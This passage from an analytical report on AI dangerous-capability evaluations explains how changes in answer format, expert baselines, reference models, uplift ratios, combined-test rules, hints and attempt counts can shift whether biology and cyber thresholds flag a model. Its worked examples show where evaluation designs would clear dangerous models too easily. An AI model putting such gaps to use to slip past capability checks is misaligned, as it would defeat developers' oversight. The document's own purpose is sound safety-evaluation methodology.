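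The evidence is mixed on whether experts and models lose equally when the answer format changes. On ProtocolQA, both seem to have lost about the same amount, so an expert baseline nearly survived the change. On CTFKnow, every model lost more than the human players did, and Mixtral fell behind them as a result. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that format also affects models differently from people in opinion surveys. That study tested only three small models, and for bias rather than knowledge, so it is at best an analogy.

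Often nobody has retested the experts in the new format. *From Small to Large* reports multiple-choice expert scores of 87% on US medical licensing questions and 90% on Indian entrance exam questions. All six larger models in its main comparison beat the 87%. Without answer options, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored about 66% across three sets of questions, according to the study's cost figures.

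Luna may not be far below the experts. If the experts lost 21 points without options, as the medical students did, they would score 66% and 69%, about level with Luna. This is a rough guess, because the students answered different questions and had five options instead of four. A firm comparison would require new scores from doctors answering without options.

### Median, percentile and consensus

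Expert baselines based on rank survive a change of format better than those based on scores. Suppose the median expert knows 40% of the items, the expert at the 80th percentile knows 60%, and everyone, including the model, guesses at random on the rest. With four options, the two experts score 55% and 70%. Without options, they score 40% and 60%, so the gap between them grows from 15 points to 20. The ranking stays the same, so a model that beat half the experts with options still beats half of them without.

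In a small group, though, such as the 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench, a percentile near the top depends on very few people. One specialist who is unusually good at eliminating wrong options could set such a baseline in multiple choice and score well below it without the options. The median of 12 scores lies between the sixth and seventh, so one such person hardly affects it. The median is also more cautious for a rule-out test, because fewer models score below it.

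A consensus baseline is the hardest to carry over to open-ended questions, because the option picked by the most experts has no exact equivalent there. The developer has to choose a new definition of consensus, and that choice can matter more than the change of format.

Suppose five experts answer open-ended questions, and each has a 40% chance of being right on any question. Their wrong answers are all different.

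| Definition of the experts' score | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the individual scores | 40% |
| The most common answer is right (at least two experts agree on it) | 66% |
| A majority is right (at least three of the five) | 32% |

A model that scores 50% beats the experts under two of these definitions and loses under the third, although everyone's knowledge is the same in every row. Real questions vary in difficulty and experts sometimes make the same mistake, so the actual differences would probably be smaller. A developer that uses a consensus baseline should publish the definition with the score and also calculate the median.

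### An older model as the reference

A developer can instead ask whether the new model is more capable than one it has already judged acceptable. If the format changes, the developer can usually rerun the old model in the new format, which is much cheaper than recruiting experts.

OpenAI used its o3 model this way before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. It had judged o3 to be below its High level, so any weaker model should be too. Wallace and colleagues compared their specially trained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. The trained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth, the tacit-knowledge test.

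That was the only multiple-choice test of the four, and the other three were open-ended. A one-point lead could easily be chance, and the tests also cover different things. But under a strict rule that the new model must not beat the reference, only the multiple-choice test would have flagged gpt-oss.

Both models have to take the test under the same conditions. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta found that its new model and the older Llama 4 Maverick both sometimes wrote badly formatted multiple-choice answers, so it used a language model to extract the answers before scoring. Doing this only for the new model would have made the comparison unfair to Llama. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, every model answered each knowledge question in a single turn without tools.

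Retesting the old model isn't enough if the new one is better at using the answer options to guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of the items. With four options per item, the old model guesses blindly on the rest and scores 70%. The new one uses clues in the options to get half of the rest right and scores 80%. The developer would flag the new model as 10 points more capable, but both would score 60% on an open-ended test.

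The more dangerous error happens when the old model is better at using the options to find the answer. Suppose the old model knows 60% of the items and scores 80% by using clues in the options. A new model that knows 70% and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores 77.5%. The developer would clear the new model as weaker although it knows more.

Multiple choice also makes models look more alike than they are. If models guess blindly among four options when they don't know the answer, the gap between their scores shrinks by a quarter. *From Small to Large* compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger models led by an average of 13.4 points without options and 10.1 points with them, and the lead was bigger without options in all six pairs. Blind guessing alone would reduce a 13.4-point lead to 10.05 points. The close match is partly luck, because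 removing the options lowered the models' scores by far more than guessing can explain.

A developer that tolerates a small increase over the reference must therefore adjust the tolerance too. A five-point increase on a four-option test corresponds to an increase of about 6.7 points in knowledge. If the developer keeps the five-point limit after removing the options, it will flag some models that would have passed under the old test.

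Reed and colleagues report that o1 and o3 tied on virology questions in single-choice format, but o3 scored higher in multiple-response format. Under a rule that o3 must not be more capable than o1, o3 would have passed in single choice, the easier format, and failed in multiple response.

This design has another weakness that no choice of format can fix. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could gradually raise the level of danger even if none is much more capable than the one before. If each new model may score up to three points above the reference and then becomes the new reference, five releases can add 15 points without any developer breaking the rule. Keeping the original reference model would prevent this, as long as somebody can still run it.

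### Uplift

In an uplift trial, lucky guesses raise the control group's score more than the score of people with the model, so answer options make the model look less helpful. Suppose people know the answer to 20% of the items without the model and 40% with it:

| | Open-ended | Four options, blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20% | 40% |
| With the model | 40% | 55% |
| Difference | 20 points | 15 points |
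| Ratio | 2 | 1.4 |

If the developer flags any model that doubles people's scores, the developer would flag this one in the open-ended format but clear it in multiple choice. To double the control group's 40% in multiple choice, people with the model would have to score 80%. They would need to know 73.3% of the items, about 3.7 times as many as the control group knows.

Adding answer options therefore makes a model more likely to reach a fixed pass mark on an ordinary knowledge test but less likely to reach a fixed ratio on an uplift test. A developer that moved all its tests to multiple choice could see scores rise and measured uplift fall with no change in the models.

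Multiple-choice questions also cap the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it. If people without the model guess among four options, they average at least 25%, so the ratio can't exceed four, the same ceiling as in Anthropic's planning trial.

A threshold stated in percentage points survives a change of format better. With four options and random guessing, the measured difference between groups is three quarters of the real one, however much the control group knows, so a 20-point threshold becomes 15 points. This conversion fails if clues in the multiple-choice questions help one group more than the other.

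Scoring rubrics can distort a ratio in the same way as answer options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in Anthropic's trials wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had preregistered a threshold of two times.

A small change in the rubric could have moved the second result over the mark. If the groups had scored 30% and 59.1%, for example, the ratio would be 1.97. If 5 of those percentage points came from easy criteria that everyone met, removing those criteria would raise the ratio to 54.1 to 25, or about 2.2. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the groups were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 and the distance from the mark may both be due to chance.

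The control group's resources must stay the same too. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. If a later control group uses a search engine that writes AI answers, they may do better than people could in 2021, which would make the measured uplift too low in any format.

### Rules that combine several tests

Developers rarely rely on one test, so the effect of a new format also depends on how they combine the results. Flagging a model if it reaches the threshold on any test is much stricter than flagging it only if it reaches the threshold on every test. Examiners call the requirement to pass every part a conjunctive rule, and *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine* found that such rules were the norm in final exams at UK medical schools.

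Counting a model as having a dangerous ability only if it passes every test is the least cautious rule, because one low score is enough to clear the model. The same requirement is cautious in a medical exam, where it keeps weak candidates out.

Anterola and colleagues give formulas for an attack in which every stage must succeed and for a stage that an attacker can complete by either of two routes. The same arithmetic applies to tests whose results are independent. The chance of reaching every mark is the product of the chances of reaching each one, and the chance of reaching at least one is 1 minus the product of the chances of missing each.

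The table applies this to three tests. A dangerous model has a 60% chance of reaching the mark on each test, and a harmless one has a 5% chance. Removing the answer options from one test cuts the dangerous model's chance on that test to 20%. Adding options to one test raises the harmless model's chance on that test to 40%.

| | Flagged for reaching any mark | Flagged only for reaching all three |
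|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, original tests | 94% | 22% |
| Dangerous model, options removed from one test | 87% | 7% |
| Harmless model, original tests | 14% | About 0.01% |
| Harmless model, options added to one test | 46% | 0.1% |

The "any" rule still usually catches a dangerous model when one test becomes harder, because the other two tests can flag it, but it raises more false alarms when one test becomes easier. The "all" rule has few false alarms, but one harder test cuts its chance of catching a dangerous model by two thirds. Both effects would usually be smaller with real results, which aren't independent because a capable model tends to do well on every test.

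With refusals counted as correct, GPT-6 Astra missed only the ProtocolQA mark among its biology tests, so an "any" rule would flag it but an "all" rule would not. OpenAI uses neither rule and treats Astra as High.

Averaging results from tests with different formats is a compromise, but a change of format can still shift the result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a warning line for biological troubleshooting by averaging experts' error rates on BioLP-bench, which is open-ended, and ProtocolQA, which is multiple choice. The line is 41.3%, and a model with a lower error rate is a cause for concern.

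If ProtocolQA dropped its multiple-choice options, the threshold would have to change a lot. Experts get about 62% of BioLP-bench and 21% of the multiple-choice ProtocolQA wrong. The median expert in OpenAI's test got 58% of the open-ended ProtocolQA wrong, which would raise the average error rate across the two benchmarks to 60%. A model that matched the experts on BioLP-bench and the open-ended ProtocolQA would look about 19 points safer than it should if the old threshold were kept.

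The same framework sets a threshold of 55% for hazardous knowledge, based on an expert score of 60.5% on WMDP-Bio, an expert-level score of 80% on predicting protein toxicity, and refusal rates of 80% on two other tests. The 55% matches the average of the two error rates and the two refusal rates. If removing the options from WMDP-Bio raised a model's error rate by 30 points, its average would rise by 7.5 points, making it look safer. More refusals would also raise the average, so a change in refusals could hide a change in knowledge.

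Some developers run a cheap test first to decide whether to run an expensive one. If they remove the multiple-choice options from the first test but keep its threshold the same, a dangerous model may score too low to reach the second. The staged rule then works like an "all" rule, because the developer flags a model only if it reaches both thresholds.

Amazon did something similar for its Nova Premier model, although *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) says only that benchmark results guided the second stage. In that stage, the firm Nemesys Insights chose 120 open-ended biology prompts and had three experts score each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly avoided another 18%. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

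The choice of rubric could decide the verdict here as easily as the choice of format. A pass mark of 8 would flag the model on accuracy but not on completeness. Nemesys Insights instead judged that the model often showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold.

### Completed tasks

A threshold can also require the model to finish a task, such as breaking into a simulated network. Such a task has no answer options to remove, but changing the hints or the number of attempts can still change the result.

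Hints can change whether a model crosses a threshold. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss and o3 on five simulated networks, no model completed any network without hints, but some attempts with hints succeeded. A threshold of "completes at least one network" would therefore clear every model when tested without hints and flag some when tested with them. A developer that changes its hints should rerun an older model on both versions of the test to measure the effect.

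More attempts also make success more likely, but usually by less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, because a model often repeats its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues allow for this by adding an exponent, α, to the formula. For a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success instead of near certainty. Using this formula, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them.

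A 75% threshold would therefore flag gpt-oss if the developer allowed 400 attempts, but not if it allowed 12. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but are likely to deter someone who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system. A developer should choose the number of attempts based on the threat it has in mind and keep that number the same across models.

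Biology has few thresholds of this kind. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that measures a whole attack the way AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, does. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's trials with experts, which outsiders can't repeat.

### Conditions and directions of error

The table gives the direction of error when a developer removes the answer options without meeting the condition. Adding options generally reverses the direction. "Clears too many" means the developer clears models that the old test would have flagged.

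| Design | Keeps the same verdicts if | Error if options are removed and the condition fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark | The developer resets the mark to match the same knowledge | Clears too many | Derived; Sam and colleagues show that even informed judges may lower a mark too little |
| Median expert | Experts take the new format and lose about as much as models | Clears too many if experts aren't retested, or if models lose more | Derived; mixed evidence from ProtocolQA and CTFKnow |
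| Expert at a high percentile | As for the median, with a group large enough that one person can't set the score | As for the median, with more random error | Derived |
| Expert consensus | As for the median, with the same definition of consensus | Either direction, depending on the new definition | Derived |
| Older model | The developer retests it, and both models benefit equally from options | Clears too many without a retest; either direction with one | Derived; Reed and colleagues report a real change of verdict |
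| Uplift ratio | The developer recalculates the ratio for the new format | Flags too many, because the ratio rises | Derived |
| Any mark reached | Every test keeps its own verdict | Clears slightly too many | Derived |
| All marks reached | Every test keeps its own verdict | Clears far too many, because one low score is enough | Derived |
| Average of several tests | The developer recalculates the line whenever one test changes | Clears too many, in proportion to that test's weight | Derived |
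| Completed task | Attempts, hints, tools and time limits stay the same | No effect from options; fewer attempts or hints clear too many | Wallace and colleagues for hints and attempts |
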